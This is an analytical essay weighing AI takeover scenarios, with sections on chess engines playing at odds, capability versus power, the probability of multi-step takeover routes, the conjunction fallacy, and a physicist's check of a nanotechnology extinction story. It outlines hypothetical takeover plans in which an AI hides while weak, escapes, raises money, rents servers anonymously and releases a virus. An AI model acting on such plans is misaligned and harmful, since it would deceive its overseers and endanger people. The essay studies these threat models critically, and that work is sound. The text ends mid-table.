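In chess, a much stronger player can give *odds* by removing one or more of their own pieces before the game begins. Titotal played the chess engine Stockfish at odds and won about 90 percent of his games when it was missing its queen, about half when it was missing both bishops, and about 2 percent when it was missing only a rook. He concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and that someone following Miles's reasoning would have wrongly predicted that Stockfish would win without its queen.

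But Stockfish is a poor choice for this test. It looks for the best move against an opponent who will also find the best moves, so it doesn't exploit typical amateur mistakes. Contributors to another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have developed versions for playing with pieces missing. These versions avoid exchanges and set problems that people often get wrong.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reported a match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The following year Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost to Leela 14 to 2 at knight odds and then tried rook odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) added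 results against players in the world's top 50 and from a slow tournament against a weaker field.

| Engine plays without | Opponents | Time for each human | Engine's wins, draws, losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
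| Rook | Field with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | Leela Chess Zero |

An extra rook would normally decide a game between masters. In Jerusalem the engine still did well, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. Everyone who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. The engine kept the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something.

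By the project's estimate, strong human players performed about 600 rating points better at the slow time limit than in games of a few minutes. A person rated around 2400, the level of an international master, should break even against the engine at rook odds if the game is slow. Thinking time also matters in takeover stories, because the people in them may have months to respond or only minutes, depending on when they notice.

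Larger handicaps do defeat the engine, but they have to be larger than most players would expect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the engine played without its queen and its opponent played without a knight. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Kaufman expects the engine's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

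These figures may overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts games at many handicaps, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder handicap once they start winning, and that they play too fast because the engine moves quickly. In the discussion below it, someone who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess reports beating the engine when it started without knights and bishops. It took them nine attempts and about 40 minutes, and they won mainly by exchanging pieces whenever they could.

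titotal was right that a large enough advantage beats skill, but his experiment underestimated how large that advantage has to be. Stockfish usually lost to an amateur rated 1100 when it started without its queen. By December 2025, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a human needed to be close to international-master strength to break even in blitz against its queen-odds version. The earlier result was only a lower bound on what a chess engine could do without a queen. Treating it as an upper bound would have proved badly wrong within a few years, and it is easy to make the same mistake with the failures of today's AI systems.

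The engine also had advantages that an AI attempting a takeover would lack. By that month the odds versions had played more than a million games, and they could lose without consequence. They could also see the whole board, and their opponents couldn't shut them down. An AI that tries to seize a data centre and fails may not get a second attempt, and it can't rehearse against the real defenders without alerting them.

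### From capability to power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the general argument. They argue that capability is not the same as power. A system may do a task extremely well and still have little ability to change its surroundings, because people control the money, machinery and permissions. They want policy to focus on keeping capability from turning into power.

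This objection goes to the weakest point in MIRI's case, the move from outperforming scientists to having a decisive advantage. The chess results support it to some extent, since an engine's skill is worth less with each piece it gives up, and an AI that starts with no property is like an engine missing most of its pieces. Titotal also argues that if people discovered a rogue AI early, it would face the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity, and its intelligence would offer little protection against a missile aimed at its servers. He adds that a less intelligent AI that people can control might help them beat a much more intelligent one.

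A reader replied to titotal that a malevolent AI wouldn't announce itself while it was weak. The reader argued that detecting deceit is a contest of intelligence, so people wouldn't learn there was a fight until the AI had already made sure it would win. Titotal concedes that secret information, new technology and betrayal, none of which exist in chess, all favour the cleverer side.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that people will notice in time, but it doesn't restore the general argument, which now depends on the AI staying hidden while it gains power, and that can fail. A concrete story serves better here because a critic can examine how it tries to show capability turning into power, as with Karnofsky's allies who rent property or Ricón's company with a fictional founder. The critic can use Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction to decide where to look, but the distinction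 doesn't prove that every such attempt would fail.

Ricón has a different complaint about the general argument. Yudkowsky coined the term *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being fairly sure that a very intelligent agent will reach its goal while having little idea how. The usual example is that a person in the tenth century who tried to list every way to cool a room would never have thought of air conditioning. Ricón answers that people then didn't know the relevant physics, whereas people now roughly know the laws of physics. They can't foresee all the details of an AI's plan, but he thinks they can foresee most of its main stages, such as getting money, gaining access to computers and finding people or robots to act for it.

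Ricón makes an exception for software. In 2021 Google researchers analysed an attack that took over phones through an old image format. The attackers had used the format to build a working computer inside the program that read the image. Ricón expects more surprises like this wherever cause and effect are strict and a machine can simulate them with little computation, as in code and games. He doesn't expect them in politics, where he doubts that any agent could work out which small action today would start a civil war in Brazil. If he is right, chess is good evidence about hacking but much weaker evidence about the rest of a takeover story.

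Ricón has similar doubts about nanotechnology and persuasion. He admits that he hasn't read the main technical books on nanotechnology, and attributes the disagreement about it partly to people's training. Mathematicians, philosophers and programmers tend to think, as the physicist David Deutsch argues, that someone with the right knowledge can do anything the laws of physics permit. People with an engineer's outlook suspect that the laws forbid more than anyone can prove from first principles, and know that building physical things is hard. Hitler's speeches, which some writers cite to show how far skilled oratory can go, worked on a country that was already angry about its defeat in the First World War. Ricón argues that no speaker could have convinced the same crowds that paperclips were the only thing worth making. He also knows of no irresistible persuasion techniques, though advertisers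 have had strong reasons to discover them.

Defenders of the lower bound can give up the plans that need nanotechnology or unlimited persuasion, because losing them reduces the most an agent could achieve only if no remaining plan does as well. Ricón himself thinks that dangerous plans remain, because an AI that can pass for a human online and match a master con artist doesn't need to hypnotise anyone. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft of Ricón's essay, added that even if taking over people's minds is hard, taking over an army of robots would be comparatively easy, and governments may build one well before AI reaches human level.

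The lower bound also depends on the defences, which can change. Ricón argues that the odds in a conflict between AI and humanity are not fixed, and recommends work on computer security, protection against engineered diseases, and coordination among the owners of large computing centres. Each of these can make a given plan less likely to succeed, even if the agent stays the same. For instance, a plan that depends on renting servers anonymously gives a lower bound only while the companies renting them out don't check who their customers are.

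## Why is a possible story not thereby a likely one?

A story can be believable at every step and still probably fail as a whole. Take a story with five steps, in which an AI escapes, raises money, hires a laboratory, releases a virus and keeps the power stations running. A reader's *credence* in a claim is the probability that the reader gives to it. Suppose the reader has a credence of 0.7 that the AI could manage each step, and treats the steps as independent, so that learning that one would work doesn't change the credence in the others. If each step has only one method, the credence that the whole route would work is

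0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The route is *conjunctive*, meaning that every part has to hold. Now give each step a second method, as good as the first and independent of it. The step fails only if both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.3² = 0.09. The credence in the route rises to

(1 − 0.3²)⁵ ≈ 0.62.

Each step is now *disjunctive*, meaning that only one of its methods has to work. But the increase depends on the methods being separate. An AI might plan to earn money by programming or by trading shares, but find that both require a bank account in a false name. If the two methods always fail together, the second adds nothing and the figure falls back to 0.17.

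Links between steps instead make the whole route more probable. If one unknown fact decided all five steps, the route would be as probable as a single step, 0.7. A milder link is more realistic. Suppose the reader thinks the AI is equally likely to be strong, so that any given method works with probability 0.9, or weak, so that it works with probability 0.5. Each method still works with an average probability of 0.7, but the results change.

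| What the reader assumes | One method per step | Two methods per step |
|---|---|---|
| All steps and methods are independent | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Steps are independent, but both methods for a step fail together | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The AI is either strong or weak, and the reader doesn't know which | 0.31 | 0.59 |

In the last case, we are unsure how strong the AI is, so success at one step makes success at the others more likely. This raises the chance that a route with one method per step works. But if one method fails, the other is more likely to fail too, so a second method adds less to the chance of success than before.

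These numbers are credences that a takeover is feasible. For one to happen, someone must also build such an AI, it must want to take over, and people must fail to stop the takeover before it can begin. If the reader gives each of these conditions a probability of 0.5, given the earlier ones, then 0.62 falls to about 0.08. At 0.9 each, it falls only to about 0.45. A takeover story can't help the reader choose between these figures, because its author assumes all three conditions.

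### One route out of thirty-two

If a takeover has five steps and an AI could carry out each in two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, and a story describes one of them. Even if the AI were certain to win, the story would have only about a 3 percent chance of coming true if the AI picked its route at random. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore call their own story improbable and its outcome probable without contradiction.

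But the story doesn't show that the other 31 routes exist. The rise from 0.17 to 0.62 comes entirely from the second methods, and a story with one method per step doesn't include them. An author who answers a criticism by saying that the AI would find another way is relying on the general argument again, and needs separate evidence for it.

Telling more stories supports a forecast of takeover only if the stories don't share a weak step. Joshua Clymer's mirror-life mould and the biological weapons in *AI 2027* both require an AI to design or obtain organisms that kill on an enormous scale, even though they look like two methods. Evidence that such organisms are much harder to design or obtain than the stories suggest would weaken both.

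### Soares on the many ways to fail

Three years before the Sable story, Soares made a related claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He believes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and survival is the narrow target, and he wrote that people kept thinking he believed the reverse. He put the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90 percent.

He supports this with a list of things that have to go right, in three groups. The first concerns the state of the world. There must be some way to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, a leading organisation must know about it and accept it, and governments must not get in the way. The second group is technical. For example, researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The third concerns the organisations that build AGI, which must tell real solutions from fake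 ones, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

If survival requires all of these, ruin requires only one failure, so "survival is conjunctive" and "ruin is disjunctive" are the same claim. Soares gives no probabilities for the separate conditions, but three invented ones show how the reasoning works. If each group of conditions has a 46 percent chance of being met, and the groups are independent, the chance of ruin is

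1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90.

If the groups always succeed or fail together, it is only 0.54.

Soares anticipated this objection and accepts that the conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also admits that some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make good teamwork unnecessary. He thinks the conditions are correlated mainly because they depend on humanity's general competence, which he rates low, citing the US federal government's handling of COVID-19. He writes that adding more problems to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. His 90 percent estimate therefore depends much more on his low opinion of institutions than on the length of the list.

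Soares's disjunction also covers the ways people can fail, whereas the arithmetic above covers only the routes open to an AI. In the replies to his post, titotal, the blogger who tested chess at odds, complained that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Titotal added that an AI might do things people don't want without causing human extinction. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered with the general argument from superior intelligence. That argument supplies the missing premise only if superior intelligence brings superior power.

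Another commenter, RAB, thought Soares was instructing newcomers more than arguing against informed critics. The post left out some ways that things could go well, such as an early accident that prompts a huge effort to avert disaster, a later arrival of AGI, or slower progress after that. Bensinger replied that Soares was mainly writing for people who already knew he was pessimistic but didn't understand why he called the risk disjunctive. Soares does explain that, but RAB's complaint is fair if a reader treats the post as an argument for 90 percent, because Soares, who calls his list a toy model, mostly states that each condition is necessary and gives little support for this.

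### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple stage fallacy* for the error of splitting an event into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a final number that is too low.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an explanatory website, sets out his main example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" through the first state contests to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each. Six such chances multiply to

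0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75 percent.

Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than he looked beforehand, so his chances in the later ones should rise. The same applies to the strong-or-weak AI in the table. Before the story starts, its chance of managing the fifth step by a single method is 0.7. If it manages the first four, it is probably a strong AI, and its chance of managing the fifth rises to about 0.87.

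Yudkowsky's charge covers several mistakes. When estimating a stage's probability, people may forget to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, or they may assume it but not change their other beliefs enough. They may treat an optional stage as necessary, as Silver did with his last stage, a convention fight that never took place because Trump won enough delegates. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a sceptic who keeps adding stages can make almost anything look improbable.

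Splitting the money step in the five-step story into three parts shows how the last mistake works. The AI has to open an account, find a client and get paid. If the reader gives each part a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole step falls from 0.7 to about 0.34, though nothing about the AI or the banks has changed. To be consistent with the original 0.7, the three parts would need about 0.89 each. Many people hesitate to give numbers that high because they have learned to distrust overconfidence. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the method especially dangerous for them, and he concludes that nobody should use it.

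That goes too far. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Multiplying the probability of each stage, given the earlier ones, yields the correct probability for the whole sequence if the inputs are correct. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defended staged estimates after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had made each number conditional on the earlier stages and had explained this in a footnote. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none he thought worth counting. He also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would lead him to sign up, so he wasn't a sceptic looking for extra stages.

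Kaufman accepts that it's hard to imagine the earlier stages as having really happened, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures. But he thinks two bad examples are too few to condemn a method that businesses use all the time. They estimate what share of people will pass each stage on the way to becoming customers, and he says the results are usually better than a single guess. He gives no figures for this. Unlike writers about AI, businesses can also count how many people passed each stage in the past.

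Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* found a different fault with Silver's forecast. It criticised his site, FiveThirtyEight, for committing to the six-stage theory, and argued that it was possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. On that view, the larger mistake was sticking to the forecast as evidence against it grew.

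*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) applies the charge to AI takeover, and claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers even when each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. People may usually get low answers this way, but whether a particular estimate is too low depends on how someone made it. A critic who multiplies the conditional probabilities of the steps in Clymer's story and concludes that the story probably won't happen has made no mistake. If the critic then concludes that takeover probably won't happen, the charge is fair, because the AI might use a different method at any step. To support that conclusion, the critic would need to estimate the AI's chance of completing each step by any available method, and check that every step is necessary.

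Soares's list of conditions for survival is also a multiple-stage argument, and it makes survival look improbable in the same way that Silver's list did Trump's nomination. If survival doesn't require all of his conditions, or if meeting the early ones makes the later ones more likely to be met, ruin is less likely than the list suggests.

### Why detail is persuasive

Yudkowsky worries that splitting an event into stages makes it seem too improbable, but psychologists have found that telling it as a story can make it seem too probable. Adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, because every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. People often judge the more detailed description to be more likely, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

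Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested professionals as well as students. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few large answers from dominating) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and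 0.47 percent for both events. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together could not be more likely than the suspension alone.

They found the same pattern when they asked 245 Canadian students in April 1982 about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent.

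Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When the list said he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked that above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the list said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Takeover stories usually supply both a cause and a motive, such as a company's haste and an AI's wish to avoid being switched off.

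Each forecaster in the Poland study saw only one version, so the result doesn't mean that they contradicted themselves. Reading about an invasion might reasonably lead someone who hadn't thought of one to raise their estimate of a diplomatic break. In the same way, a takeover story can give a reader good reason to raise their estimate of takeover if it describes a route they had missed. But however far their beliefs shift, the reader should still consider takeover at least as likely as the story, because takeover happens whenever the story comes true.

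Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can usefully establish that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on judged probabilities, but can be highly misleading as the main way to assess probability. They added that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A reader can follow an AI's plan but won't picture the many small mishaps that might ruin it. The same bias can also lead a reader to underestimate the probability of takeover, if there are many improbable routes to it and the reader considers them one at a time.

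Later work suggests that the conjunction fallacy is real but doesn't appear in every case. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2021 attempt by Chandrashekar and colleagues to repeat a 2001 experiment. They found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and the atlas lists the outcome as mixed. The experiment used personality sketches, so the result is only weak evidence of how strong the effect is for political scenarios.

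### Imagining an election

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people aren't given a detailed account of it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups didn't differ in the win-loss record they predicted. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely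 when it is easier to imagine.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes many later experiments with similar results, on subjects including sport and people's own performance on puzzles. It also describes an earlier experiment, from 1977, that is closer to a takeover story. Lee Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later do a particular thing, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but they still came to think the patient was more likely to do it.

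### Does it help to say that a story isn't a prediction?

That result suggests that a disclaimer may not do much. None of the experiments described here tested the words "this isn't a prediction", but several compared labels that told people whether a text was true. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) ran two experiments in which they gave a total of 392 students a speech, described either as a real event or as a dramatic creation. The speech was no more persuasive when labelled as fact. *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, by Appel and Maleckar, reports an experiment with 186 participants. The story they tested changed beliefs more than an unrelated story did, whether they introduced it as non-fiction, fiction or fake.

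Correcting a story after people have read it may not work well either. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment in which people read a supposedly factual story and then learned that it was inaccurate. They tried to correct for the false information, but not effectively, and the story's influence on their beliefs could persist even when they thought less of the source.

The label "fiction" means that the events didn't happen, whereas the disclaimer "not a prediction" is about how probable they are. A reader could accept that a story is not a prediction and still take a general lesson from it, perhaps that AI systems lie or that governments react slowly. The author might even want that.

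The word "could" may also mislead. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) asked people to complete sentences about products whose performance varied. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people typically said that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the extreme outcome, which is usually unlikely. But in another experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes. If "could" works the same way, an author who writes that an AI could kill everyone may mean only that this is the worst case, while readers think it is likely.

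Two other remedies have better evidence. One is to ask people for numbers of cases instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked about numbers of men out of 100, and had students first estimate how many were over 55, only 11 percent made this error. An author could ask readers to imagine 100 attempts at the plan and estimate how many would get past each step.

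The other remedy is to have people explain a different outcome. Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that this reduced the bias as long as the second outcome seemed plausible, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. An author who wants a takeover story to serve only as an existence proof could follow it with an equally detailed account in which the same AI tries the same plan and the laboratory's staff report it.

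## What happened when a physicist checked the nanotechnology story?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been telling his nanotechnology story for more than a decade before he wrote the 2022 version that critics usually quote. An earlier version appears in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), his chapter in a book on global catastrophes. An AI that thinks much faster than people works out how proteins fold, orders some from commercial laboratories, and has someone combine them into a very primitive molecular machine. That machine builds a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week after the AI solved the folding problem. He then made an early form of the lower-bound argument, adding that this was only the method he had thought of himself. An AI running a million times faster than a human brain would fit more than 19,000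 years of thinking into that week, and might find a better way.

A later version, at least ten years old by 2023, has more generations of machinery and ends with "diamondoid" nanotechnology, machines made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky stopped there because anything more advanced would be overkill from a human point of view.

The 2022 version, the "lower-bound model" mentioned earlier, is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. The AI gets internet access, orders proteins by email, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular factory, which builds the real machinery. That machinery runs on sunlight, copies itself using elements from the air, spreads around the world and kills everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as his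 example because people have analysed its minimum capabilities in some detail.

He also recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without a computer the size of a planet. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts many of these shapes from the order of the molecules in the chain, and it doesn't need an enormous computer. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2 appeared.

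Yudkowsky is right that this objection failed. But the story needs an AI that can design new proteins that will assemble themselves into a factory, which is harder than predicting how a natural protein folds. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that evolution's success in finding proteins that fold reliably doesn't show that folding is easy to predict in general, because evolution had billions of years and discarded the failures. In its usual mathematical form, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. This objection would be serious if the AI had to predict how any protein would fold, but it needs only one set of proteins that works, and it can choose ones whose folding is easy to predict.

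### Gluing a brick and tearing the hand away

The blogger titotal, whose chess games at odds appeared earlier, is a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (September 2023), he examined the later part of the story, in which the machinery is made of diamond-like material. He read the research on such machinery and wrote to the one experimenter who had tried to build with diamond for the main project in the field. He warned that he wasn't a specialist in the subject.

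He did not find the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in the scientific literature. The earliest use he could find was a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. "Diamondoid" on its own is an established term. Most chemists use it for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, the simplest of which is adamantane. But nanotechnology enthusiasts apply it to almost any strong, stiff material with a dense network of bonds, even sapphire, which contains no carbon.

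The idea of building with such materials goes back to Eric Drexler, who proposed in his 1991 doctoral thesis that factories could work at the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build one. They planned to use *diamond mechanosynthesis*, in which a tool holds a reactive group of atoms and presses it against an exact spot on a surface. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random until they react. The collaboration hoped to demonstrate the technique on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. It planned to finish the first three stages by 2023 and have factories on sale by 2030.

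titotal went through one representative simulation. Its goal was to place two bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface. He compares the task to laying a brick when the only method is to glue your hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then tear your hand away. The brick may come away with the hand. The simulated tool was a diamondoid cage with germanium atoms at the corners that held the carbon, because carbon should separate from germanium more easily.

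Attaching the carbon to the surface released about 3 electronvolts (a unit used for the energy of single chemical bonds), so that step should happen readily. Removing the tool and leaving the carbon behind took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine can supply by pulling. But pulling the carbon off the surface along with the tool took less energy. In simulated runs, the germanium tool failed to deposit its carbon four times out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time. The researchers thought one success in five was enough to prove the concept, but not enough for manufacturing.

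A later paper by the project claimed that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this odd, since the carbon would have to end up in the higher-energy position in every run, but he said he didn't know enough about the method to judge it. A commenter suggested that the higher-energy position could still be favoured, because atoms tend to settle where their *free energy* is lowest, and free energy depends on disorder as well as energy.

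The researchers also found that two tools would fuse if their carbon ends met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen atoms off its neighbour. One tool working alone could avoid both problems, but a factory would need huge numbers of tools side by side.

### Ten months in Nottingham

As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. Only one team of experimenters joined, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He had come to the project as a critic. In a 2004 debate, he called even its most basic proposed reaction "practically near-impossible", partly because nobody could reliably line up one tool with another.

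His team started work in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of its surface. To place atoms on a surface, researchers first need to see it atom by atom, using a microscope that scans it with a very fine tip. The tip often loses its shape. On silicon, an operator can repair it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and bring it back. Preparing a clean, flat diamond surface was also laborious, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C and cooling it routinely produces flat terraces. The team moved to silicon and managed to flip atoms back and forth like a mechanical switch, but never deposited carbon on diamond.

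Moriarty told titotal, "We are a long, long, loooong way from the scenario Yudkowsky describes." He said nobody had used such a microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, more than three decades after IBM researchers first moved single atoms with one. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, molecular factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He also noted that enthusiasts had predicted their arrival much too early. In 1999, Yudkowsky reported Drexler's estimate of 2015 and guessed that they would arrive by 2010.

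The Nottingham experiment is evidence about what one team could do with the instruments of 2008. It doesn't show that physics forbids diamond machinery, and titotal doesn't claim it does. But it weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the analysis of nanotechnology had found what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds". For diamond, that confidence rested on theory, and the theorists hadn't foreseen that experimenters would struggle even to see the surface. titotal calls this the sort of practical problem that is almost impossible to predict without working in the field. An AI that had only read the theoretical papers could have missed it too.

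### Carbon on silicon

titotal described diamond mechanosynthesis in 2023 as "fairly dead", although one reader replied that at least two private companies were still pursuing molecular manufacturing. Since then, a company in Ottawa called CBN Nano Technologies has reported a series of successes with mechanosynthesis on silicon. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of its papers.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which reverses the usual arrangement of the microscope. Normally a sharp tip moves over a flat sample, and the operator can't be sure which atoms are at the end of the tip. Here the moving part ends in a flat silicon terrace, and tall, identical molecules stand on the sample beneath it. Each molecule acts as a fine tip that images the terrace. The operator removes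 an iodine atom from the top of one molecule, which leaves its end highly reactive, and moves the chosen spot on the terrace over it. The two surfaces approach in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a reaction occurs. The operator can then inspect the result with a neighbouring molecule. This goes a long way towards solving the tip problem that had frustrated Moriarty.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-coated silicon, first removing two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon, where the carbon attached much less often. They also designed another tool that removes silicon atoms.

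| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of the two pairs into a chain of four carbon atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
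| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

The tool that places carbon has a core of adamantane, the simplest diamondoid, with a germanium atom holding the carbon pair. The design is close to the one in the old simulation and raises the same question of which bond breaks when the tool pulls away. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium-carbon bond is about as strong as the carbon-silicon bond (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts), so either might break. In practice the germanium bond nearly always broke and the carbon stayed on the silicon. Preparing the site raised the tool's success rate from 54 percent on bare silicon to 93 percent.

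titotal had written that depositing one pair of carbon atoms on a surface "turned out to be too hard". On silicon, that is no longer true. The company's researchers also drew an X from nine pairs, and a chain of four carbon atoms is at least a start on the three-dimensional structures that Moriarty said nobody had built. These experiments don't show that the same thing would work on diamond.

They are also very far from a factory. The team worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269°C, and used up one molecule for every pair it placed. If each placement succeeds 93 percent of the time and nobody can repair mistakes, the chance of 100 correct placements in a row is

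0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007.

A machine that copies itself would need far more than 100 placements. The redesigned tool might be able to make repairs, because Blue and colleagues used it to pick up stray silicon atoms. All these results come from preprints by the company developing the method, so other laboratories still need to confirm them. The results are evidence against titotal's pessimism about the first step of the collaboration's plan. They give little reason to move his date for the last step earlier, and he made that date conditional on research continuing at its 2023 pace.

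### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepted in a reply to titotal that ordinary science probably wouldn't produce molecular factories within our lifetimes. But he thought the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways to take over.

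Kokotajlo argued that a self-copying factory made of diamondoid might be impossible, but if it is possible, a galactic empire of superintelligences could surely build one in a million years. The remaining question is how much less than a galactic empire would be enough. That depends on whether clever ideas, computing power for simulations, or laboratory experiments run out first. Nobody knows how much of each is necessary, so he argued that readers should spread their credence over many orders of magnitude. A million superintelligences could do many orders of magnitude more research than humanity has done, so it is plausible that they would do enough.

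| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
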